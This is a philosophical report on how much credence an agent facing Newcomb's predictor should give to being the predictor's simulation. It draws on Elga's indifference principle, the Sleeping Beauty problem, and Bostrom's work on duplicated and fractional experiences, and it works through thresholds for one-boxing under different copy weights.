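# Partial and redundant copies: how much weight to give the chance of being a predictor's simulation

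## Why the weight of a copy matters when facing a predictor

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

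Robert Nozick, who first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969, gave an argument for each answer, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still introduces the problem with both arguments. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that the predictor has very probably foreseen the agent's choice, so an agent who takes one box very probably leaves with $1,000,000, while an agent who takes both very probably leaves with $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the predictor filled the boxes before the agent chose, so taking both brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever it holds.

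Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Its followers take both boxes, since nothing they do now can change the contents. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an act as evidence about the rest of the world, including what the predictor did, so its followers take one box. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of 1,071 philosophers endorsed taking one box and 39% endorsed taking both. Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, the figures were 21% and 73%.

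### The simulation argument

Both of Nozick's arguments leave out how the predictor manages to be right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson started from that question in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005) and argued for one-boxing without assuming that the choice influences the past. A person can base the choice on anything. Aaronson imagines someone who remembers summer camp, counts the letters in a few remembered words, and takes one box because the total is odd. A predictor who can foresee this can foresee everything else about the person too, a task Aaronson calls "you-complete". He argues that such a predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of the person, so the person facing the boxes cannot tell whether they are the original or the copy. If they are the copy, their decision affects the predictor "in an ordinary, causal way", as he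 put it again in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013).

The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, reached the same idea independently, and reports that the journal *Mind* rejected a paper he wrote on it some twenty years earlier. His version assumes functionalism, the view that the right processing produces a mind, whatever material carries it out. If functionalism is true, the predictor's simulation is a conscious being with the agent's thoughts. Neal uses this to answer one of Nozick's best arguments for two-boxing, that a friend who could see inside both boxes would certainly advise taking both. Neal replies that if the agent is the simulation, the friend may not be there, and a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking only one.

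Suppose the agent gives equal credence to being the original and to being the simulation. If it is the original, one-boxing costs $1,000. If it is the simulation, one-boxing makes the predictor put in the million. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so even CDT favours one box. This figure appears in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, and in the fullest treatment so far, Neal (2026), *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. On the evidential calculation, the gain is $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy, which is about twice as much when the accuracy is near 1. Neal explains that the causal figure is the benefit of one choice by one of two deciders, and that if both take one box, the two benefits add up to $999,000.

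A predictor might do well without simulating anyone. A reader of Aaronson's post objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain, and added that once the simulation argument became famous, the predictor could check whether a person had heard of it and accepted it. Neal similarly grants that statistical patterns could make a predictor accurate enough for CDT and EDT to conflict, and he thinks one should take both boxes against such a predictor. But an accuracy of, say, 0.9999 would require predicting even a person whose choice depends on whether a pencil lead breaks, and he sees no way to do that without simulating thoughts in detail. The original simulation argument covers only predictors that simulate in this way.

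It also assumes that the simulated agent cares what the real one earns, since a simulation that the predictor will soon switch off gains nothing from the money. Aaronson stipulates this. Neal argues that indifference would be bizarre, because the simulated person has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure of not being the real one. He doubts that indifference is even coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute, so concern strictly for "me" would exclude one's own future self too. He adds that an agent who would not care if simulated should choose as though it were certainly real, in which case CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Partial concern can be enough, though. With the usual sums and equal credences, a simulation that valued the real agent's dollar at a cent would still have ample reason to take one box. From here on, we assume that the simulated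 agent cares fully.

### Dividing credence between locations

Assigning equal credence to being the original and being the simulation needs a separate defence. These credences are self-locating, meaning they are degrees of belief about who, where or when one is, given a description of the world. An agent facing a simulating predictor may know every fact about the set-up, including that there is one original and one simulation, and still not know which one it is.

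*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Adam Elga, 2004) gives the standard argument for splitting such credences evenly. Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from people who never lie. It says that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate's experiences always match his, so the duplicate is reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil. He can't use his memories of an evil childhood to tell which one he is, since the duplicate has them too.

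The general principle, which Elga calls Indifference, is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it as "me, now". Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals are in states that they could not tell apart from the inside. Without the restriction to a single possible world, everyone would have to give as much credence to being a brain in a vat as to being the person they seem to be, which Elga regards as absurd.

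Elga argues from the case of a sleeper called Al. Researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of Heads and, whatever the result, duplicate Al overnight. When Al wakes, there are four possibilities: Heads and he is Al (HA), Tails and he is Al (TA), Heads and he is the duplicate (HD), or Tails and he is the duplicate (TD). Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe.

- His credence in Heads is 10%.
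- It would still be 10% if he learned that he was Al.
- It would still be 10% if he learned that either HA or TD was the case.

The second and third claims imply that P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] equals P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)], so TA and TD are equally probable. Together with the first claim, this implies that HA and HD are also equally probable, so Al has even odds of being himself.

The controversial claim is the one about learning "HA or TD". Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake after Heads and only the duplicate wake after Tails, keeping the other in a coma. Whoever wakes knows precisely that HA or TD holds and, according to Elga, has learned nothing about the coin. This may assume what it sets out to prove, because waking tells the sleeper nothing about the coin only if being Al and being the duplicate were equally likely to begin with. Someone already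 more confident of being Al would take waking as a sign of Heads. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, argues more broadly that indifference principles confuse risk, where there are chances to go by, with uncertainty, where there are none, and that they lead to incoherence in some paradoxical cases. Still, for an agent and a perfect simulation of it, nothing seems to favour one location over the other, so an even split is the natural place to start.

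The principle of indifference does not apply once the two states differ in a way the agent could notice. Brian Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, proposes a graded version for agents who are unsure whether they could tell the difference. Suppose universes of type X contain 10 beings who certainly share your observations, and universes of type Y contain 100 who each have a 50% chance of sharing them. If the two types are equally common, you are five times as likely to be in a Y universe as in an X universe, because each of the 100 beings counts for half.

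The principle also does not settle what to do when the number of copies depends on chance, because the possibilities then lie in different possible worlds. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) discusses the test case. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and give her a drug in between that erases her memory of the Monday waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed Heads? Halfers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing, since she knew all along that she would wake. Thirders answer 1/3.

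Elga argues for 1/3 in two steps. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so Tails-and-Monday and Tails-and-Tuesday get equal credence. If instead she learned that it was Monday, the researchers might as well not have tossed the coin yet, and her credence that a fair coin will land Heads should be 1/2, so Heads-and-Monday and Tails-and-Monday also get equal credence. All three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3. In general, thirding, unlike halfing, weights a possible world by the number of copies in it.

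Neal supports thirding with a bet. At each waking Beauty may accept a wager that pays her $2 on Tails and costs her $3 on Heads. A halfer who judges each wager on its own expects to lose 50 cents and declines. But someone who always accepts wins $4 after Tails and loses $3 after Heads, an average profit of 50 cents per experiment.

Cooper and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right only 75% of the time and tosses a coin to decide how to work. On Heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On Tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. The Heads world therefore contains one decider and the Tails world two, as in Sleeping Beauty. The agent's credence that it is the simulation is 1/3 under thirding and 1/4 under halfing.

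Both credences lead to one-boxing when the prize is $1 million, but they lead to different choices when it is $2,500. With the smaller prize, always taking one box yields an expected 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875, while always taking both yields 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625. A thirder following CDT compares 1/3 × $2,500 ≈ $833 with 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $667 and correctly takes one box. A halfer following CDT compares 1/4 × $2,500 = $625 with 3/4 × $1,000 = $750, takes both, and is $250 worse off on average.

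Halfers can reply that the fault lies with CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halfing, concedes that a halfer who follows CDT will accept a bet that is sure to lose. It points out that a thirder who follows EDT can do the same, and concludes that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty to use. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) also pairs CDT with thirding and EDT with a form of halfing. But the simulation argument relies on CDT, so anyone who uses it has good reason to be a thirder.

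### The weight and its threshold

So far the simulation has counted either fully or not at all, but real simulations might not fit either case. Neal notes that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain. He guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being quite similar to the agent, but that for some people, that being would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the agent. He also asks whether a computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, would host one conscious being or two.

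Let the original agent have weight 1 and the simulation weight *w*, and let credence be proportional to weight. The agent's credence in being the simulation is then *w*/(1 + *w*): one half when *w* = 1, one third when *w* = 1/2, two thirds when *w* = 2. Let *d* be the amount by which the simulated choice changes the chance that the predictor fills the box, *M* the prize in the opaque box and *K* the sure sum in the transparent one. If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing gains *dM* on average. If it is the original, one-boxing loses *K*. CDT favours one box when

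[*w*/(1 + *w*)] × *d* × *M* > [1/(1 + *w*)] × *K*,

and multiplying through by 1 + *w* leaves

*w* × *d* × *M* > *K*.

With the usual sums and *d* = 1, any *w* above 0.001 is enough to favor taking one box. The million is so large that an agent would still take one box at odds of almost a thousand to one that it was the original, which is why the literature could assume an equal split for years without much argument. If the prize shrinks to $1,500, the threshold rises to two thirds, which corresponds to a credence of 40% in being the simulation. An agent who gives the copy a weight of 0.6 then takes both boxes, while one who gives it 0.7 takes one.

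| Prize *M* (with *K* = $1,000) | Smallest *w* for one-boxing, *d* = 1 | Smallest *w* for one-boxing, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $2,500 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| $1,500 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

In the bottom right entry, the predictor acts on its simulation only half the time and the prize is $1,500, so one-boxing raises the expected contents of the opaque box by $750 but gives up $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore the better policy. An agent with *w* = 1 two-boxes, but an agent with *w* = 2 mistakenly one-boxes, which shows that an agent can give a copy too much weight as well as too little.

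### Four tests for a stable credence

An agent who means to act on such a weight needs more than a formula for calculating it. The credence must also be stable, which here means that it passes four tests. These tests are this report's own working standard, and no author in the literature proposes them as a group.

1. Redescription: the credence does not change when someone describes the same set-up in a different way.
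2. Smoothness: small physical changes produce only small changes in the credence.
3. Insulation: changes that leave the prediction alone do not move the credence.
4. Agreement: the choices that the credence supports agree with the ex ante optimal policy, the way of choosing with the best expected payoff as judged before the problem begins, counting how predictions vary with the policy.

An engineer could describe Neal's error-correcting computer as a single machine with redundant parts or as two machines running in lockstep. If the first description gives *w* = 1 and the second *w* = 2, then with a prize of $1,500 and *d* = 0.5 the agent's choice depends on which description is used. A theory of weights must either find a physical fact that determines *w* or give both descriptions the same *w*.

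Smoothness requires that a slight change in a simulation not cause a large jump in the agent's credence that it is the simulation. Suppose a simulation counts fully as long as the agent could not tell its state from the original's, and counts for nothing once there is a noticeable difference. Then at some point a slight change in the shade of the simulated room's wallpaper would drop the agent's credence from one half to zero. Elga's principle does not imply this, because it stops applying once the difference is noticeable, but a theory that extends it to rough copies easily could. Tomasik's graded weights avoid the jump, and a view that allows fractional numbers of minds might too.

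Insulation should apply to the ratio that the decision uses, which is the credence in being a simulation whose answer counts divided by the credence in being the original. Suppose the 75% predictor also runs a simulation on Heads, but discards the answer and fills the box at random as before. The prediction depends on the agent exactly as it did. A thirder's total credence in being a simulation rises from 1/3 to 1/2 because there are more simulations, but the ratio stays at 1:2. Halfing still violates Insulation, because the halfer's ratio rises from 1:3 to 1:2. With a prize of $2,500, adding the discarded simulation is enough to switch the halfer from two-boxing to one-boxing.

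Agreement with the policy judged best before the problem begins ties the credence to results. Cooper and colleagues caution that if the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, an agent who reasons causally at any later time will see no benefit in committing to one box, because the commitment cannot affect the DNA. The test uses the policy that is best in the evidential sense, which counts the link between policy and prediction however it comes about.

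For a simulation that always chooses as the original does, one-boxing is the better policy whenever *dM* exceeds *K*. CDT with weight *w* leads to one-boxing whenever *wdM* exceeds *K*. The two conditions match for every choice of sums only if *w* = 1, so the test gives a weight of 1. A simulation that sometimes chooses differently requires a different weight. That number is the starting point for a weight derived from a dependence function, which describes how the prediction varies with the agent's policy.

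Agreement requires only that the best policy be ratifiable, so a credence can pass even when worse policies are ratifiable too. A policy is ratifiable if CDT gives an agent who expects to follow it no reason to depart from it. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997, and Cooper and colleagues restate, that the ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable for a thirder where predictions depend on the agent only through exact copies. But a ratifiable policy is not always optimal. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that the policies CDT and thirding jointly support are exactly those that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum, and in some problems a policy can meet those conditions without being the best one.

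## Whether identical copies add up, and how there could be a fraction of one

Elga's argument for splitting credence evenly assumes that Dr. Evil and his duplicate are two subjects with separate experiences. If two identical brains share a single experience instead, it is no longer obvious what an agent is dividing its credence between. So we need to know whether a perfect simulation adds a second experience before asking how much a faulty one counts.

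*Quantity of experience* (Bostrom 2006) discusses two brains that are identical down to the last atom. Duplication is the view that they have two experiences, which feel exactly alike. Unification is the view that there is one experience, which both brains produce. Both views assume that a brain's physical state settles what it experiences. The dispute is about the number of experiences, not the number of people, since one person might have two experiences at once and two people might share one. Bostrom argues that the dispute is more than verbal because the answer affects what we ought to do and what we can learn.

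### One experience or two

Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there is no objection to making it on grounds of suffering. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torture should become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere. He thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case random processes would, with probability one, produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because every possible experience would occur whatever anyone did.

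His other argument concerns evidence. Physicists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, even if that is the true value, some observers read 3.1 K because their instruments or senses fail. Given Duplication, observers who read 2.7 K vastly outnumber them, so a reading of 2.7 K is evidence for 2.7 K. Given Unification, each possible experience, specified to the last detail, occurs exactly once whatever the temperature is. Readings of 3.1 K are then as common as readings of 2.7 K, and no reading supports any hypothesis. Even if there were more possible ways of seeing 2.7 K than of seeing 3.1 K, a reading of 2.7 K would still not be evidence, because that surplus would exist whatever the true temperature was.

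The same difficulty arises in physics, without any assumption about consciousness. In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) describe a toy universe that passes through many cycles, each of them red or blue and each with a chance *p* of containing an observer. One theory says all the cycles are red, and another says only some are. Suppose we see red. If we conclude only that at least one observer sees red, the probability of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*R*, where *R* is the number of red cycles. With *p* at 1% and a thousand red cycles, this is already 99.996%, so a theory with a million red cycles does almost no better. To tell the theories apart, we need an assumption about which observer we are. If we are equally likely to be any observer in the universe, seeing red favors the all-red theory, because under that theory every observer is certain to see red.

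But if we assume only that we are equally likely to be any of the observers who see red, the two theories stay tied. So duplication alone does not let what we see count as evidence for one theory over the other. We also need a principle that connects the numbers of observers with what one should expect to see. Bostrom acknowledges this, since his account of evidence includes a "methodological postulate" that he defends in other work.

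A believer in Unification could also add a principle for weighting experiences. Page (2001), in *Mindless Sensationalism*, identifies an experience by its content alone and gives each one a weight, which he describes as its level of reality. An experience of reading 2.7 K could then be a single experience and still far outweigh any experience of reading 3.1 K. Weighting would also answer the argument about pain, if copying a suffering brain raised the weight of its suffering. Bostrom expects any such repair to be less natural than counting two experiences. That seems right, but once weights replace numbers of copies in both arguments, the two views disagree about much less than they seemed to.

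Bostrom could find only one explicit opinion in the literature, and it favoured Unification. It came from Arnold Zuboff, whom Closer To Truth's *Arnold Zuboff* also credits with first formulating the Sleeping Beauty problem. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines that a mad scientist has put your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other. Electrodes feed both the same signals, so you notice nothing when the scientist instantly swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate. The scientist then swaps the other three quarters, one at a time, until the two brains' matter has completely changed places. It is natural to think after each swap that you stayed where you were, yet if the scientist had picked up the two brains and exchanged them, we would say that you had moved to the other end of the table.

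Both procedures end with the same matter in the same arrangement. Zuboff finds it very implausible that the difference in their histories could put you at opposite ends of the table, and concludes that there was only one experience, which you were having at both ends. He compares an experience to a novel: two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* are two books, but they contain one novel and one Huck. Cutting the books in half and swapping the halves changes what we say about the books but does not change the novel.

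Bostrom replies that two experiences exist at every stage, one for each lump of brain matter on the table. There are two whether we say that the brains have changed places or that they have stayed put and traded their matter. This seems a sufficient answer. If two ashtrays of the same design exchanged quarters of their material, we would be just as unsure which was which, but there would still be two ashtrays. Zuboff thinks that experiences are not like ashtrays, but the brain swap was meant to show this difference and fails to do so.

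Zuboff also argues from probability. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm cell out of some 200 million reached the egg, and the same was true of each of your ancestors. If any conscious being would have been you, your existence required no such luck. Your existence is therefore overwhelming evidence for that view, much as a thousand coins all lying heads up are evidence that the coins are double-headed. The comparison is doubtful, because anyone born in your place could have drawn the same conclusion. The argument would also prove far more than Unification, since it implies that everyone is the same person, which Zuboff accepts.

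### What each view implies about an exact simulation

Suppose a predictor runs one exact simulation and fills the opaque box if and only if the simulation takes one box. If Duplication is true, there are two experiences, Elga's principle gives each half the agent's credence, and *w* is 1. As before, the expected gain from one-boxing is $499,500.

Under Unification, a single experience occurs both in front of the boxes and inside the predictor's computer. The agent cannot sensibly ask which one it is, because it is in both places, and its choice has both effects. One-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million and also gives up the $1,000, so the net gain is $999,000. This is twice as large, but the threshold is the same, and one-boxing is better whenever the prize exceeds $1,000.

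The agreement extends to the 75% predictor, which simulates the agent only if its coin lands Tails. With a prize of $2,500, a thirder who accepts Duplication takes one box. Someone who accepts Unification counts one experience in each world, and so gives Heads and Tails a probability of 1/2 each. One-boxing then loses $1,000 on Heads and gains $1,500 on Tails, for an average gain of $250. The one-boxing policy is better by the same amount when judged in advance.

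A simulation should not get a weight of 0 just because it adds no new experience. Zuboff holds that an experience is the same one wherever and whenever it occurs. No occurrence is the real one, so the original and the simulation both still count. For an agent facing a single exact simulation, it therefore makes little difference which view is true. Bostrom's most vivid objection to Unification suggests instead that a repeated brain state produces no experience. He imagines that your brain starts to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain in the universe is ever in, and stops at 10:34, when it enters states that have already occurred elsewhere.

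### Splitting a computer in two

Whether identical copies add up matters more when there is neither clearly one simulation nor clearly two. To study such cases, Bostrom accepts Duplication and adds a weak form of computationalism, the view that a powerful enough digital computer running the right program would in fact have experiences. His example is a computer made of copper wires that runs a simulated mind inside a simulated world. The program takes no outside input, so two reliable computers that start it in the same state will always go through the same sequence of states.

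He then turns one such computer into two.

1. Signals travel along a copper wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane that divides the wire lengthwise. No current happens to cross it.
3. We slide a thin insulating sheet into the wire where the imaginary plane was.
4. We cut through the insulation and move the two halves of the wire far apart, adjusting the power supply so that each half carries the voltage and current of the original wire.

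Doing the same to every wire, memory register and logic gate produces two computers running the same program. There was one experience at the start, and given Duplication there are two at the end. Imagining a plane cannot have created the second experience, and neither can moving the halves apart, because they were already working independently. So inserting the insulating sheet must have created it.

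No current was crossing between the halves, so the sheet removes only a counterfactual dependence, a fact about what would have happened in other circumstances. Before we insert it, blocking the upper half of a wire would send current around the obstacle through the lower half, so the halves work as one machine. Afterwards, changing the inputs to one half would not affect the other. The philosopher Colin Klein explains computation by the dispositions of a machine's parts instead of by counterfactuals. On his account, inserting the sheet also creates the second mind, because only then do the halves have separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal.

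The argument is persuasive if one accepts its premises, but its conclusion is odd. The sheet creates a second conscious mind even though every electron could move just as it would have moved without the sheet. Anyone who thinks that experience depends only on what actually happens in a machine must explain the second mind some other way or reject Duplication. This matters to someone facing a predictor because adding plastic film to the predictor's hardware could double the number of simulated minds without changing the prediction. This is part of the wider problem of duplicated hardware.

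### Copying a part and partly copying the whole

Bostrom next considers adding the insulation gradually, for example piece by piece through the computer. At first each logic gate has a duplicate, and the two outputs merge before reaching the next pair of gates. This adds no experience, because a single gate's computation is too simple to produce one. The separate stretches then grow to cover two gates in a row, then many, until a large part of the circuit has a duplicate that runs independently for some time. According to Bostrom, a second experience exists when the added circuit would have produced an experience if it had existed alone.

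If the added circuit duplicates only the part of the simulation that handles a toothache, there are two toothaches and one experience of seeing the boxes. Each toothache is complete, and the only thing that varies in degree is how much of the original experience is duplicated. This need not trouble the agent much, because a toothache alone includes no thought about being in a simulation and no choice of boxes. A duplicated fragment could affect the agent's credence only if it were large enough to include the agent's deliberation.

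The other way is to insert the insulation everywhere at once, but so thin that it leaks. Bostrom models each leaky spot as a random device that lets a signal through with probability *P*. There is one computer when *P* is 1 and two when it is 0. If the devices settle at the start and stay fixed, we can see which parts of the circuit they have cut off from each other, and the case is like inserting the insulation piece by piece. If they keep switching and *P* is fairly large, signals cross constantly and the halves cannot act independently.

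However, every device might by chance block every signal for a whole run. With *P* at one half and only a thousand switchings, the odds against this are about 10^301 to 1. The two halves would then have worked separately throughout. One might count two experiences, or one might hold that a machine carries out a computation only if it does so with some reliability, and that the halves merely behaved as though they were two computers. But reliability comes in degrees, so if it matters, the existence of the second experience seems to come in degrees too. Bostrom asks whether we should say that there are 1.78 experiences.

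He shows that the problem does not depend on Duplication, because a single computer with unreliable gates raises it too. An AND gate should output 1 when both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the gates sometimes give the wrong output, but on one lucky run the computer passes through exactly the states that a perfect machine would have. He distinguishes three ways this could happen.

- Each gate has a sound core that a chance device sometimes disables, and on this run the device disables none of them. The computer has carried out the program.
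- The device disables some of the gates, but their random outputs happen to be correct. The computer has only mimicked the program, because some of the necessary dispositions were switched off.
- The gates have no sound core. Each is disposed to give the right output with a probability of, say, 99%, and on this run they all do.

We can imagine a series of computers with less and less reliable gates, from gates that never make errors to gates whose outputs have nothing to do with their inputs. The first computer runs the program and the last does not. In any computer between them, all the gates are equally unreliable, so we cannot say that it produces some fragments of the experience and not others. Bostrom also finds it implausible that the whole experience vanishes at some exact level of noise. He concludes that an experience can exist to a degree, and suggests treating the degree as a quantity,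 so that a computer might produce 0.85 of an experience.

This differs from producing 85% of the contents of an experience. A person with 0.3 units of a pain feels it exactly as someone with a full unit does. There is less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person has it than when two do. Bostrom uses this against an argument by David Chalmers, who imagines replacing a man's neurons with silicon chips one at a time. Chalmers argues that if the man's experience faded along the way, his bright reds would turn to pale pinks while he still sincerely reported bright red, and it is hard to believe that he would be so wrong about his own mind. Bostrom points out that the quantity of red experience could fall to zero without the red ever looking paler, so the man would not be failing to notice any change in the quality of his experience.

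The agent therefore cannot find *w* by introspection and has to work it out from facts about the machine. Bostrom gives no formula for this, and his 0.85 is only an example. He requires only that the quantity be 1 for perfectly reliable gates, be 0 for purely random ones, and vary smoothly in between, and many formulas meet those conditions. Suppose each gate gives the right output with probability *r*, so that *r* = 0.5 is pure chance. One candidate is 2*r* − 1. Another, from information theory, is the capacity of a channel that transmits a bit correctly with probability *r*. For gates that are right 92.5% of the time, the first formula gives 0.85 and the second gives 0.62. With a prize of $1,500, the threshold is 0.67, so an agent who uses the first formula takes one box and an agent who uses the second takes both.

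### Counts that have no exact value

Perhaps no formula is right because there is no exact quantity to find. Bostrom considers the possibility that it is indeterminate whether the noisy computer runs the program. He answers that we could still adopt fractional numbers to make our concept of mind more precise, since it is too vague for such cases.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, defend a broader thesis that leaves both options open. By a conscious subject they mean a bundle of experiences that someone has together, such as the warmth of tea, the taste of a cake and the memory of a town. They imagine a system that starts with no brain and changes by tiny steps until it is clearly conscious. Unless it was conscious all along or never becomes so, either consciousness appears suddenly at one step or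 there are stages at which the number of subjects is neither clearly zero nor clearly one. They think a sudden appearance would be surprising because the physical changes are so gradual, and they know of no published naturalistic argument for it.

They say that in the middle stages the number of subjects could be intermediate, with an exact value such as 0.3589, or indeterminate, neither definitely zero nor definitely one. One leading theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it through a "global workspace" to many other processes. If a workspace of size 1,000 gave no subject and a workspace of size 2,000 gave exactly one subject, we might assign fractions to the sizes in between, but we still wouldn't know whether the fraction should rise in a straight line or along some curve. They note that it is not obvious what could make a system 0.8 of a subject rather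 than some other fraction. We could commit to less by giving the number of subjects as the open interval from 0 to 1, or as the set {0, 1}.

Many people find it inconceivable that there could be anything between having an experience and having none. However faint we make an imagined experience, it still seems to be a whole experience until it is gone. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that asking us to imagine an in-between state is contradictory, because we would have to imagine a definite way it feels to be something that doesn't definitely feel any way. That is a fair answer, but it gives no positive reason to believe in in-between cases. The reason comes from the physical gradation, and it depends on the theory of consciousness. They mention that integrated information theory, which measures consciousness mathematically, always yields a whole number of subjects but lets tiny physical differences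 change that number.

Their argument supports Bostrom on sharp cut-offs but undermines his use of exact fractions. It also applies to his piece-by-piece account. If a doubled circuit produces a second toothache once it is "comprehensive enough", then adding one more gate must at some point create a complete second toothache, a kind of jump he rejects for noisy gates. So the amount of experience probably also increases by degrees as parts are doubled.

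### From a quantity to a credence

An agent who knew that the simulation had 0.85 of an experience would still not know how confident to be that it was the simulation. Srednicki and Hartle make the general point about exact copies. A physical theory may predict how many copies of us there are, but it contains no information about which one we are. We also have to assume a probability of being each copy, and they call this set of probabilities a xerographic distribution. Equal probabilities are the natural choice, but Srednicki and Hartle regard that choice as an assumption too. In *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015), the physicist likewise assumes a distribution, which can be uneven.

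Page comes closest to giving a rule for quantities. He proposes that the probability of having a particular experience is proportional to its weight, as though the experience had been drawn at random from all that exist. He pictures God creating every experience and spending longer on some than on others. The weight doesn't change how an experience feels, so a toothache hurts just as much whatever its weight. A quantity of experience would have to behave this way to serve as a copy weight. But Page derives his weights from the quantum state of the universe using operators that he deliberately leaves unspecified, and he admits that he cannot prove that some experiences are more real than others. An earlier paper on the same framework, *Sensible Quantum Mechanics*, lists as an open question whether electronic computers contribute significantly to the total. If they do not, even a flawless simulation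 would have a weight close to 0.

Elga's principle conflicts with using the fraction as a weight. A simulation with 0.85 of an experience feels exactly like the original, so the principle gives it half the credence and a weight of 1. It would do the same for a simulation with 0.01 of an experience. The weight would drop to 0 only when the quantity reached 0 and nobody was there. To use the fraction, an agent must therefore amend the principle so that credence is proportional to quantity. The best reason for doing so is Bostrom's claim that fractional changes in quantity are the same kind of change as going from one experience to two. If two copies deserve twice the credence of one, it is a reasonable extrapolation to give 0.85 of a copy 0.85 times as much.

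### A simulation worth 0.85

Suppose the predictor runs a single simulation on unreliable gates, the quantity of experience is 0.85, and every gate happens to respond correctly. The agent knows this, and that the predictor will fill the opaque box if and only if the simulation takes one box. The prediction is sure to match the choice, so one-boxing is the better policy for any prize above $1,000. The table shows when CDT favours one box under different ways of treating the 0.85.

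| Way of handling the number | Credence in being the simulation | Weight *w* | Prize above which CDT favours one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga's principle, unamended | 50% | 1 | $1,000 |
| The fraction as the weight | 45.9% | 0.85 | $1,176 |
| 85% chance of one experience, 15% of none, thirding | 45.9% | 0.85 | $1,176 |
| 85% chance of one experience, 15% of none, halfing | 42.5% | 0.74 | $1,353 |
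| A range of weights from 0.8 to 0.9 | 44.4% to 47.4% | 0.8 to 0.9 | $1,111 to $1,250 |
| A range covering everything between 0 and 1 | 0% to 50% | 0 to 1 | no prize is enough for every weight |

An agent who does not believe in fractional experiences can treat 0.85 as the probability that the simulation has one whole experience. A thirder then has the same credence in being the simulation as someone who uses the fraction as a weight. There are two subjects with probability 0.85 and one with probability 0.15, so the credence is 0.85/(2 × 0.85 + 0.15), or 45.9%. A thirder therefore need not decide whether 0.85 is a quantity or a probability.

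Thirding usually applies to uncertainty about facts such as how a coin landed, but here the agent may know every physical fact and be unsure only which theory of consciousness is true. A thirder who starts out 85% confident in a theory on which the simulation is conscious becomes 92% confident in it just by having an experience. This reasoning always favours theories on which more things have minds, which looks like a poor method for settling a philosophical question. An agent who rejects it is a halfer about theories, and its threshold rises to $1,353.

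A range of credences is the most honest response to Schwitzgebel and Nelson's doubts, but it helps only if it is narrow. With weights from 0.8 to 0.9, the agent lacks clear advice only for prizes between $1,111 and $1,250. With the open interval from 0 to 1, the agent lacks clear advice even for a prize of $1 million, since some weights in the range are below 0.001. The agent would then need a further rule, such as using the midpoint or assuming the worst, and choosing that rule would in effect be choosing the weight.

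The fraction does well on the test of smoothness because it is designed to change gradually with the reliability of the gates. Elga's unamended principle fails the test, since the weight falls from 1 to 0 as the last trace of experience disappears.

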